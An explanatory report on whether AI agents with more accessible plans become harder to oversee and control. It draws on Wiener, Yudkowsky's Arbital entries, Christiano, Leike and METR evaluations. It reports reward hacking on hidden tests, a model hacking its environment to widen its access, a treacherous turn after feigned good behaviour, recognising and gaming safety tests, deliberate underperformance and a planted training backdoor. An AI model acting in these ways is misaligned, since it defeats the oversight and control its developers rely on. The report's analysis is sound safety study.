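# Does a larger space of plans make capable AI harder to oversee and control?

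## What plans, oversight and control mean here

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching what an AI system does, judging it, and stepping in when something goes wrong. It has become more important as AI agents have spread. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines these as systems that take actions independently to pursue complex goals over time, with outside tools and only limited or intermittent human oversight. A chatbot returns text for a person to use as they choose, while an agent can write and run software, send emails and spend money on its own. More capable agents can find more courses of action that the people responsible for them never considered. Researchers disagree about whether oversight might only take more work as agents improve, or might fail in a way that extra work does not fix.

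A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, that an AI system could follow. Researchers also call this a policy or strategy. For a parcel-delivery driver, a route through twelve addresses is a plan, and so is the rule "go to the nearest address left on the list and avoid roadworks". Accessible plans are those a system can both find by its own search and carry out with the tools and permissions it has. The driver's accessible plans exclude routes that use an alley she has never heard of or a bus lane her permit does not cover.

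The agent is the AI system under oversight, and the overseer is everything that checks its work and behaviour, whether people, tools or other AI systems. At the delivery firm, the agent is the driver and the overseer is the dispatcher together with his tracking map. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play while AI systems run, sets a strict test for human overseers. A person qualifies only if they have been systematically prepared for the job and can consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary. By that test, the dispatcher need not approve every turn, and doing so would not alone make him an overseer. For example, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes officers who approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic,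 without examining or understanding how the system classified people.

Part of the overseer may be an AI model. A monitor is a model or program that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags misbehaviour, much as the firm's software might flag a van that has stood still for an hour. An AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 detected many cases of cheating, according to *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models.

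Oversight, in the narrow sense, means observing and judging what an agent does, plans or thinks. Control means being able to prevent, stop or reverse what it does, whatever its aims. A dispatcher who sees on the map that a van has left its area has oversight. If he can also cut the engine from his desk, he has control. Much of the literature calls both oversight. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), for example, uses the word for checking outputs and requesting explanations, but also for taking over by hand or stopping the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats a list of four things an effective overseer needs, which separates the two ideas. Epistemic access is the ability to find out what is going on, and causal power is the ability to change it. The other two are self-control and fitting intentions. The distinction matters because people may be able to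 block an agent's plan without understanding it, just as a bank can freeze a payment it does not understand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as one safety layer inside a larger arrangement for managing risk, since it cannot address every risk.

A proxy is the measurable score that training or instructions push an agent to raise, which can differ from what people want from it. The delivery firm pays per parcel marked "delivered", while its customers want the parcel in their hands. Reward hacking is raising the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose, as when the driver marks forty parcels delivered and leaves them behind a hedge. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an early AI case in which human supervisors rewarded a system for grabbing a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the camera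 and the ball, and the supervisors rewarded this because it looked like a grasp.

Newer systems do this in more technical ways. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's capability depended heavily on how it treated the cheating, so the reward hacking also made the overseer's measurement less reliable.

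### Counting plans

Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions at each step. It has 10^5 (100,000) possible plans of 5 steps and 10^20 plans of 20 steps. In general, b actions at each of n steps give b^n plans. A checker that checked a million plans a second would take a tenth of a second to check all the 5-step plans and about three million years to check all the 20-step plans. If the checker were ten times faster, it could check all the plans that are one step longer in the same time.

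The number of possible rules grows even faster than the number of fixed sequences, because a rule must specify an action for every situation that could arise. If each action can have two outcomes, a 5-step rule must cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations. With 10 actions to choose from in each situation, there are 10^31 possible rules, compared with 100,000 fixed sequences.

Real runs are much longer than 20 steps. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes how the small company gave an agent an iPhone app business to run for 24 hours. The agent made 1,129 tool calls (uses of outside software), 908 of which were commands to the computer's operating system. With ten options per call, there would be 10^1129 possible paths, and a command line offers far more than ten options.

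An agent's behaviour depends on which plans its search reaches and which of those it ranks highest, so the number of possible plans can't by itself establish how likely harm is. Nearly all of the 10^20 plans are useless, like driving a van around one roundabout all day, and any agent searches only a minute part of the set. Suppose one in a million of the 20-step plans does harm. That makes 10^14 harmful plans, but an agent that picked at random would choose one only about once in a million tries. An agent whose scoring favoured those plans could choose one nearly every time from the same set.

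Ngo and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts an action's results and one that scores those results. Better predictions usually mean fewer mistakes, but if the scoring is systematically biased, they can lead to worse outcomes, because the agent then plans "more competently towards the wrong goal".

A plan that nobody foresaw may also be harmless. UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* describes an experiment in which MIT researchers left 13 AI agents alone on a simulated desert island for 30 hours. Six of the agents discovered that they could throw a block farther by releasing it in the middle of a jump, which the researchers had not anticipated. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Cognitive uncontainability* raises the possibility that an AI could be less competent than a human overall and still be unpredictable, because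 it searches a part of the space of plans that humans handle badly.

### Three ways the set grows

In the formula b^n, longer plans raise n and new tools raise b. Knowledge can help the search find more of the possible plans without changing how many there are.

For some time, task length was the tightest limit on what agents could do. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026, agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. An agent's running time can differ widely from these human hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are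 Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to estimate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after an adjustment in their favour.

A system that knows more can make plans that rely on facts its overseer doesn't know. For example, a driver who has learned that one factory gate is never locked can cut ten minutes off her route by going through it. A dispatcher who doesn't know about the gate sees her van heading into a dead end, and even if he reads every step of her plan, he can't see why it works. Some useful facts are about the overseer. Ngo and colleagues argue that a system with enough knowledge of its own situation could behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in its feedback only where it predicts that nobody will detect it.

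Tools and permissions expand the space of plans more mechanically. Going from 10 to 20 possible actions per step multiplies the number of 20-step plans by 2^20, or about a million. The agent at Bottleneck Labs had administrator rights on a Mac mini, a checking account holding $250, a $100 virtual payment card and an email address. Without the account and the card, it could not have spent the company's money, however capable its model was. People normally grant such powers and can withhold them. But agents sometimes widen their own access. Ngo and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 model, which hacked its virtual environment to reach hidden information it needed for a task.

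### What "qualitatively harder" could mean

The claim that oversight becomes harder in kind, not only in degree, can be read in at least three ways. Evidence for one reading may not bear on the others.

On the threshold reading, a method of oversight that worked stops working above some level of capability. A dispatcher might catch every detour by comparing the odometer with the map, until he hires a driver who knows how to disconnect the odometer. How much more capable the agent is than its overseer may matter more than the agent's own level. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises a related experiment, in which one model reviewed another's actions and had to flag any case where the agent was pursuing a second task besides the official one. Detection accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models. If there were a threshold, accuracy in such data would fall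 sharply at some point, whereas it would decline gradually if oversight only became more difficult.

The enumeration reading is that nobody can complete a list of forbidden plans. An Alignment Forum page, *real is rich*, lists things a person could do in a real-world chess game besides playing good moves, including bribing the opponent with candy, switching pieces while the opponent looks away, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A list that forbade all of these would still omit others. Writers on AI safety call a setting with so many possible interactions a rich domain.

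This reading is probably true of most real work, but by itself it shows little, because it is also true of people. No employer has a full list of the ways staff could defraud the firm. Employers get by with audits, broad rules and locked cupboards, and they can usually recognise a fraud once someone shows them the evidence.

On the recognition reading, the overseer cannot tell that a plan is harmful even when shown it. The dispatcher reads the whole route but doesn't know that the ninth address belongs to a dealer in stolen goods. Ngo and colleagues describe how training could lead to this. Supervisors penalise the misbehaviour they catch, the system learns which unwanted behaviour goes unnoticed, and the supervisors then struggle to tell a better-behaved system from one that hacks its reward more subtly. It may help to read the agent's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes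 before it acts or answers, for as long as that text stays informative. This reading is the worst of the three for oversight, but it leaves some control, because a dispatcher who cannot judge a route can still refuse to send the van.

### The three positions

Some researchers hold that a larger set of accessible plans defeats oversight rather than just making it harder, because overseers cannot think of everything a more capable agent might do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this condition cognitive uncontainability in a 2015 Arbital entry of that title. Others answer that overseers gain from capability too, since better models also make better monitors, better checkers of finished work and better interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Paul Christiano, who has long worked on ways for AI to help people supervise more capable AI, still sees "a reasonable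 chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A third position is that designers can keep the set of accessible plans small enough to manage by limiting what an agent can search for and what its tools and permissions let it do.

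## The case that a larger set of plans defeats oversight

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built. But he worried that a machine could finish a task long before anyone understood how it had done so, and that their criticism would then come too late to prevent any harm.

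Wiener's evidence was an IBM checkers program that used a record of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it, with tactics that its opponents found original. Wiener then imagined a similar machine in charge of a nuclear arsenal. It would have to learn from war games, since fighting enough real wars to train it would probably kill everyone. In this report's terms, the war game's score is a proxy for what the country wants. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

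Wiener compared the overseer's position to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient may have sound muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Likewise, a person with a working off switch may not know when to press it. Wiener thought this kind of control without oversight was not enough.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (extracts in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Two decades later, in comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) called the later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession"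 and the fears largely unjustified.

Samuel was probably right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't require one. Every move followed from Samuel's rules and the games the program had played, yet he could not foresee the moves. The disaster in the war game would also come from subsidiary intentions, which the machine would derive from the rules for victory exactly as instructed. Samuel also assumed that a programmer writes the rules. Developers of current AI train the systems instead, and know much less about what they have put in.

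### What an overseer can hold in mind

Whether an overseer can anticipate an agent depends partly on where the agent acts. Tic-tac-toe is an easy case because two players can fill its nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, and a person who knows the basic strategies can play perfectly. Yudkowsky points out that even a perfect opponent can then only draw. Greater intelligence gives the agent no plan that the person hasn't allowed for, so the agent is cognitively containable in that game.

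This holds only while the agent is confined to the nine squares of the board. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that makes its transistors act as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, has already wired transistors into a radio when its task was to produce a circuit that keeps time.

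A domain is rich for a particular overseer when the overseer cannot search it thoroughly enough to find all the best strategies and cannot easily use its known rules to rule out particular outcomes. Chess as a formal game has far too many lines of play for anyone to search, but its rules settle which moves are possible and what counts as a win. When two people play a match in a room, they could also use bribery, sabotage or other tactics that no such rules limit.

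Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* recommends assuming at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence cannot be contained if it can do more than report which statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. That is a high probability for a disaster, but it is not proof that containment fails. The entry supports the figure with examples and the observation that most real things interact with many others, but gives no calculation.

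Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form, in which the agent knows facts that the overseer doesn't. Suppose someone in the 11th century wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run river water over the walls, even if they had not thought of it. But they would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, or recognise it as the best plan, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

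In this example, the overseer could still learn what the machine does if somebody explained the missing physics, or if the householder switched it on and felt the cold air. But an explanation from the agent helps only if the overseer can check it, and a trial run helps only if people can undo the plan. A cautious overseer could also reject every plan it doesn't understand, which would block the dangerous ones among them but also useful ones such as the air conditioner.

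Yudkowsky concedes that known physical law bounds some domains. Chemists know enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Physical interaction also doesn't guarantee control. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, but according to Arbital, an AI could hardly isolate any effect there that it could control. But Yudkowsky also points to human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another, and to history, since people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th. An overseer may therefore have much better reason to trust a limit on what an agent can do to a sealed flask than a limit on what it can persuade someone to do.

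### The nearest plan still allowed

An overseer who can't list every bad plan in advance could forbid each one as it turns up. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this might not work. If a search picks a plan because it scores well and the overseer forbids that plan, the search moves to the best plan that remains. This is often similar to the first plan, since whatever made the first score well probably makes similar plans score well too. For example, if a company forbids drivers to leave parcels behind hedges, a driver paid per parcel marked "delivered" leaves them behind the bins instead.

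The entry gives a longer example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it finds a plan to give people heroin, and when the programmers penalise that, it finds a plan to use cocaine. Once they have penalised every listed drug, it finds a plan to research a new one, then to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign. After each fix the AI goes back to being useful, so the fix appears to have worked. Its last plan is to alter people's brains directly, and by then it is capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it.

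Suppose the agent picks the highest-scoring plan it can reach, and m harmful plans score higher than the best harmless one. If each ban removes a single plan, the agent's choice stays harmful until the overseer has banned all m. With m at 1,000, the first 999 bans only change which harm occurs. A new tool could raise m again, or lower it by making available a harmless plan that outscores all the harmful ones. These assumptions alone don't determine which will happen.

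The entry lists three preconditions for the problem. The agent must choose plans for their results, or run some other search that tends to find a substitute when one option disappears. The domain must be so rich that nobody can be sure they have described every plan similar to a forbidden one. The designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess on paper does not meet the third condition, because a chess program has an exact definition of checkmate and its designers don't have to keep correcting which positions count as winning.

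There is some evidence that this happens outside thought experiments. Arbital observes that people who expect no punishment for obeying only the letter of a law often respond to a new ban with something that barely escapes it. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* cites Eurisko, an early AI program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval war game. Several times, after a rule change ruled out one strategy, Eurisko found another close to it.

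That essay also suggests training an AI to work out what its prohibitions have in common. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, its owner forbids breaking white vases, and it then breaks a blue one. Instead of banning each colour in turn, the owner could train the robot to generalise from a handful of examples to every vase. In the notation above, one good generalisation could remove hundreds of plans at once. Another commenter is hopeful because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But the simplest rule that fits the examples may be the wrong one. If a person presses a button to reward the robot, "get the button pressed" also fits the evidence, and it is simpler than most accounts of what the person wants.

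The comments under the Arbital entry contain a more basic disagreement. A commenter called Paul, evidently Paul Christiano, accepts the reasoning but sees it as an objection to only one kind of design. He argues that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises a fixed target minus a list of exceptions, because that approach "looks totally doomed". The entry's author replies that advanced agents will probably end up maximising something over a rich domain, even if their designers meant them to do only what a person would approve of. The strength of the entry's argument depends largely on who is right. Current language models don't fit either description neatly. Training pushes them towards high scores, but nobody has shown that they search for the highest-scoring plan in everything they do.

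### Good behaviour as a plan

One plan open to a capable agent is to behave well until people can no longer correct it, and then turn against them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI whose aims conflict with its makers' has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they would modify or shut down a system that misbehaved. It loses that reason once it is strong enough to succeed against them. Its good conduct beforehand gives no warning, and may even improve as the AI gets smarter and better at seeing what its makers want to see.

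To do this, an agent must have aims that extend beyond the current task, know that people are judging it, and be able to act a part consistently. A system that has such aims but is poor at the other two might give itself away, so overseers could catch clumsy attempts before skilful ones. They might not get that chance if systems pass through the clumsy stage quickly.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and put strict controls on the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm that prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. Because human interference can reduce how far such an agent achieves its goal, the agent has an incentive to deceive people and thwart their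 control if it gets the opportunity. Safety testing is unlikely to reveal this danger. A test that gives the agent a real opportunity is unsafe if the agent is capable enough to succeed, and a test that gives it a fake one is uninformative if the agent can tell.

An invented example shows how much depends on whether an agent can recognise tests. Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that an agent has harmful aims. A harmless agent always passes, and a harmful agent that can't recognise tests passes a fifth of the time. One pass cuts the chance of harmful aims from 10% to about 2% (0.02 divided by 0.92), and ten independent passes cut it to about one in 90 million. If a harmful agent would recognise every test and behave well, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the agent passes.

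Real agents may fall somewhere in between. A harmful agent that recognises nine tests in ten would pass 92% of the time, and ten passes would bring the chance of harmful aims down to about 5%. Fifty would bring it below 0.2%. So tests can stay useful against an agent that recognises most of them, provided that its mistakes are independent of one another. They probably aren't, because an agent that recognises a simulated bank once is likely to recognise it again, so a fiftieth pass in the same simulated bank adds very little.

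Overseers could also ask whether an agent is able to deceive them, which is easier to answer than whether it would. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* describes "trustedness evaluations", which use a model's abilities, above all its ability to reason without leaving readable traces, to estimate whether it could plausibly be working against its developers in secret. Developers could then treat weaker models as trusted. An agent might underperform on purpose in such an evaluation, but it would need some of the skill being tested to do so convincingly. These evaluations help to find the point at which the problem identified by Cohen and colleagues begins, but they do not give developers a way to test agents beyond that point.

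### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. The agent considers plans that its overseer did not. "The case that overseers gain from capability too" and "The case that designers can keep the set of plans small" set out two ways in which this could be false, and "Whether the overseer's gains keep up with the agent's" tests the first of them.
2. The proxy differs from what people want. "Whether more search finds more harmful plans" takes this up, along with formal results on reward hacking.
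3. Some of the extra plans score high on the proxy and do harm. The evidence is in the same section.
4. Designers built the safeguards against plans they foresaw. A monitor that can follow an agent's reasoning might catch plans that nobody foresaw, so this premise depends on "Whether the overseer's gains keep up with the agent's" and "Whether a more capable system's reasoning stays readable".
5. Blocking one plan sends the search to the next. "Whether failures in use are found and repaired in time" tests whether repairs get ahead of this process, and considers the claim that the first serious failure may be unrecoverable.

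If all five premises hold, a sufficiently capable agent will at some point choose a harmful plan that no safeguard covers. Strictly, the third premise must be slightly stronger. Some harmful plan must score higher than every harmless plan the agent can reach, because the agent won't carry out a harmful plan that ranks second. None of the five premises refers to malice or a will, so Samuel's reply does not refute them.

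The argument is also only one account of why capable systems might be more dangerous. Redwood Research distinguishes three mechanisms: more capable AIs may be more likely to have aims that conflict with their developers', people will give them more work and wider permissions, and they will be better at causing trouble if they try. The first could raise the risk even if the set of accessible plans stayed the same size.

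Redwood Research also estimates the risk from AI that developers deploy with essentially no precautions against misalignment, though it says the figures are guesses. It judges the risk from systems that triple the pace of AI research to be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure is about 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for systems just able to automate the research fully. The estimated risk rises steeply with capability, with no particular level at which oversight suddenly fails.

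### Requisite variety

Control theory has a result that looks like a proof of the same argument, the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). It concerns regulators, meaning anything used to hold an outcome steady against disturbances, as a thermostat holds a room's temperature steady against the weather. If there are d possible disturbances and r possible responses, and no single response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below d/r. With twelve disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain possible, and guaranteeing a single outcome would take twelve responses. If the agent's plans are the disturbances, then for an overseer with a fixed set of responses, the minimum number of possible outcomes grows with the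 number of plans.

The analogy fails at the second supposition, because one response by an overseer often does lead to the same outcome for many plans. A bank that freezes an account stops every fraud that depends on that account, including frauds nobody has invented yet. An overseer also needs only an acceptable outcome, not a single specific one. With *a* acceptable outcomes, the law requires *d*/*a* responses even if the supposition holds, and *a* may be very large.

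An overseer tends to lack information. Two responses, "allow" and "stop", would be enough for any number of plans if the overseer could always sort the good from the bad. Stopping everything is safe but makes the agent useless. Ashby made a related point, that a regulator can do no better than its information about the disturbance permits, and Wiener's patient with ataxia also lacks information. The analogy between an overseer and a regulator such as a thermostat also understates the overseer's problem, because the weather doesn't respond to a thermostat's settings, whereas an agent's search moves towards whatever the overseer has left open.

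### Predicting the end without the means

An overseer may not need to foresee an agent's plans. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, played moves that its programmers could not have predicted, since anyone who could predict them unaided could play as well as Deep Blue. Yet the programmers knew that it would try to win, and could be more confident of the result than of any single move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* concludes that people can reason to some extent about minds smarter than their own. In the same way, an agent might reliably cure a disease or deliver a parcel even if its overseer cannot predict how it will do so.

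The entry makes the point precise with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. She should also assume that a strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue probably has a strength she missed.

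For an overseer, then, a surprising plan from a capable agent is evidence that the agent will get what it is aiming at. Whether that is good depends on the aim. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* explicitly makes such predictions depend on knowing what the agent wants. He can predict that Kasparov will win because he knows what Kasparov wants, and that a friend driving him through a strange city will reach the airport, without predicting a single turn, because he knows the friend wants him to catch his flight. If a stranger were driving, he could infer from the driver's skill that they would arrive somewhere, but not where.

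The designers of Deep Blue wrote its aim into the program. Developers of current agents train them on proxies and then infer the agents' aims from their behaviour, but an agent planning a treacherous turn would behave as its developers hoped. The objection, which works well for a system with known aims, is therefore much weaker when people have to guess them.

Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to oversee it. Predicting that the friend will reach the airport doesn't rule out that he will jump a red light on the way. This hardly matters in chess, because a chess move can't hurt anyone. Wiener was already concerned about consequences "outside the frame of the strategy of the game", and an agent with a bank account and an email address can cause many of them while pursuing a goal that everyone shares.

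Overseers can predict some of what an agent will do without knowing its aims. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could tell that it distributes energy efficiently without knowing what the energy is for. Agents with very different aims may likewise seek many of the same things, such as money, computing power and freedom from interference. An overseer could watch for attempts to get these without knowing which plan they belong to.

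## The case that overseers gain from capability too

The five-premise argument compares an agent that keeps improving with an overseer that stays the same. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike, Holden Karnofsky and other researchers reject that comparison because they expect the overseer's AI tools to improve along with the agent. If a new model can find ten times as many ways to empty a company's bank account, the bank can use a copy of the same model to look for them.

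In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, but some of the applicants are manipulative. The child can't judge their plans, but he might get the applicants to criticise one another so that he only has to check some basic facts. Karnofsky isn't sure this would work. He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

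Leike (2022) sets a more modest target in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which he wrote while working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI. He argues that people don't need a method that can oversee every future system if they can oversee one system good enough to help with the research on overseeing the next.

### Checking and finding

The first argument for this position is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The product of two 300-digit primes has about 600 digits, and nobody has published a method that would recover the primes from it in a practical time on existing computers. But anyone who has the primes can confirm them by multiplying them together, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. The checker doesn't need to know how the finder got the answer, and a much cleverer finder would have no better chance of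 getting a wrong answer accepted.

Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP problem in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve from scratch in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, so that for many problems finding a solution is harder than checking one, but this is a conjecture. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the disproof is right, computers can do some hard searches faster than experts had assumed, though finding a solution could still take far longer than checking one.

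Leike also gives examples from outside mathematics. Shoppers can compare two phones they could never build, and football fans can tell which team is ahead. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet reviewing committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The real committees could also have agreed because both missed the same flaw.

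Machine-checked proofs are a better example. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A mathematician can check whether one of those theorems is true without trusting the model or following its reasoning, though she does have to trust Lean and read the theorem's formal statement carefully.

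Checking went less smoothly where people had to do it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven of them notable. Only one had a Lean proof. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, so checking a manuscript like that by hand probably takes longer than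 finding the result did.

Even a Lean proof certifies only the formal statement that Lean receives. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took Lean's acceptance of that proof as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

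The paper reports similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. Even when a checker is sound, an overseer may not know whether people gave it the right thing to check.

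### Checking that a plan is harmless

Lean can check the statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 because every term has an exact definition. To check "this plan is harmless" in the same way, somebody would have to define harm and write a formal model of everything the plan might affect, including customers, banks and other software. The proof would then apply only to the model, and the plan might still cause harm through something the model left out.

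The two statements also differ in logical form. An agent can prove that a number has factors by giving one example, since the claim is only that they exist, but it can't prove that a plan is harmless with one short piece of evidence, because that claim covers all of the plan's consequences.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the general claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one rests on a biased sample. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so checking is easy there by definition. He gives a counterexample in which finding a solution is trivial but checking one can be impossible. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop.

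One reply is that an overseer need not accept every program an agent submits. If nobody can tell whether a program stops, the overseer can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, a buyer who wants a pile of sand over six inches tall can refuse to measure one that might be 6.0000001 inches and ask for a bigger pile. This works well when the agent has plenty of clear solutions to offer, but less well if the agent is looking for plans that seem clear to the overseer and aren't.

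Wentworth makes that his main concern. He argues that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it only because reviewers aren't expected to catch every error. Fraud investigators, similarly, don't have to catch every case. Leike accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check. He describes a malicious AI that plants a backdoor in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick could read all the training code and find nothing wrong. If the code might break out of its test environment, the reviewer can't test it by running it, and writing a new version could be easier than checking this one.

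The best answer to Wentworth is that an overseer might have a second AI search for flaws and then check only the flaws it reports. Proving that a large program has no security holes is hard, but confirming a particular hole is usually easy once somebody has pointed it out. If others doubt that the hole is real, the person who found it can settle the matter by using it to attack the program. Entries in the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, also tend to be easy to recognise after somebody explains the trick.

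But a system that confirms reported flaws cannot confirm that none remain. After a thousand repairs, an overseer still doesn't know whether the program is safe or the AI searching for flaws has just stopped finding them. Wentworth adds that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they could not recognise even with help, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. The reply is to look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm. If these were common, that would be strong evidence against the hopeful position.

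### Splitting a judgement into parts

A person may be unable to judge a large question, such as whether a company's accounts are honest, but able to judge each of its parts. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei built on this idea in 2018 when they proposed iterated distillation and amplification. Their proposal is related to factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines as splitting a difficult task into subtasks, each of which a person can solve in a manageable time.

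1. A person answers many small questions, such as whether an invoice matches a delivery, and developers train a model to give the same answers.
2. The person takes a larger question, such as whether one branch's accounts are honest, splits it into small questions, gives these to copies of the model and combines the answers. This is the amplification step.
3. Developers train a second model to give the combined answer directly. This is the distillation step, and it makes the slow process fast.
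4. The person uses copies of the second model on a larger question still, and so on up to the whole company.

If every question splits into 20 parts, four levels of splitting produce 160,000 small questions. No auditor could read that many, but nobody has to combine more than 20 answers at a time.

The weak point is that the question may not split cleanly into parts. Suppose two branches of a company each pay the same supplier for the same lorry. Each invoice matches a delivery note and each branch's accounts look honest, so the fraud shows up only when somebody compares the branches. A good auditor would add "did two branches pay for the same thing?" to the list of parts, but she would have to think of that question first.

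Errors can also build up. If a judgement depends on 500 small answers and each is right 99.9% of the time, all 500 are right only 61% of the time. Asking several copies the same question reduces random mistakes but does little about mistakes that every copy makes.

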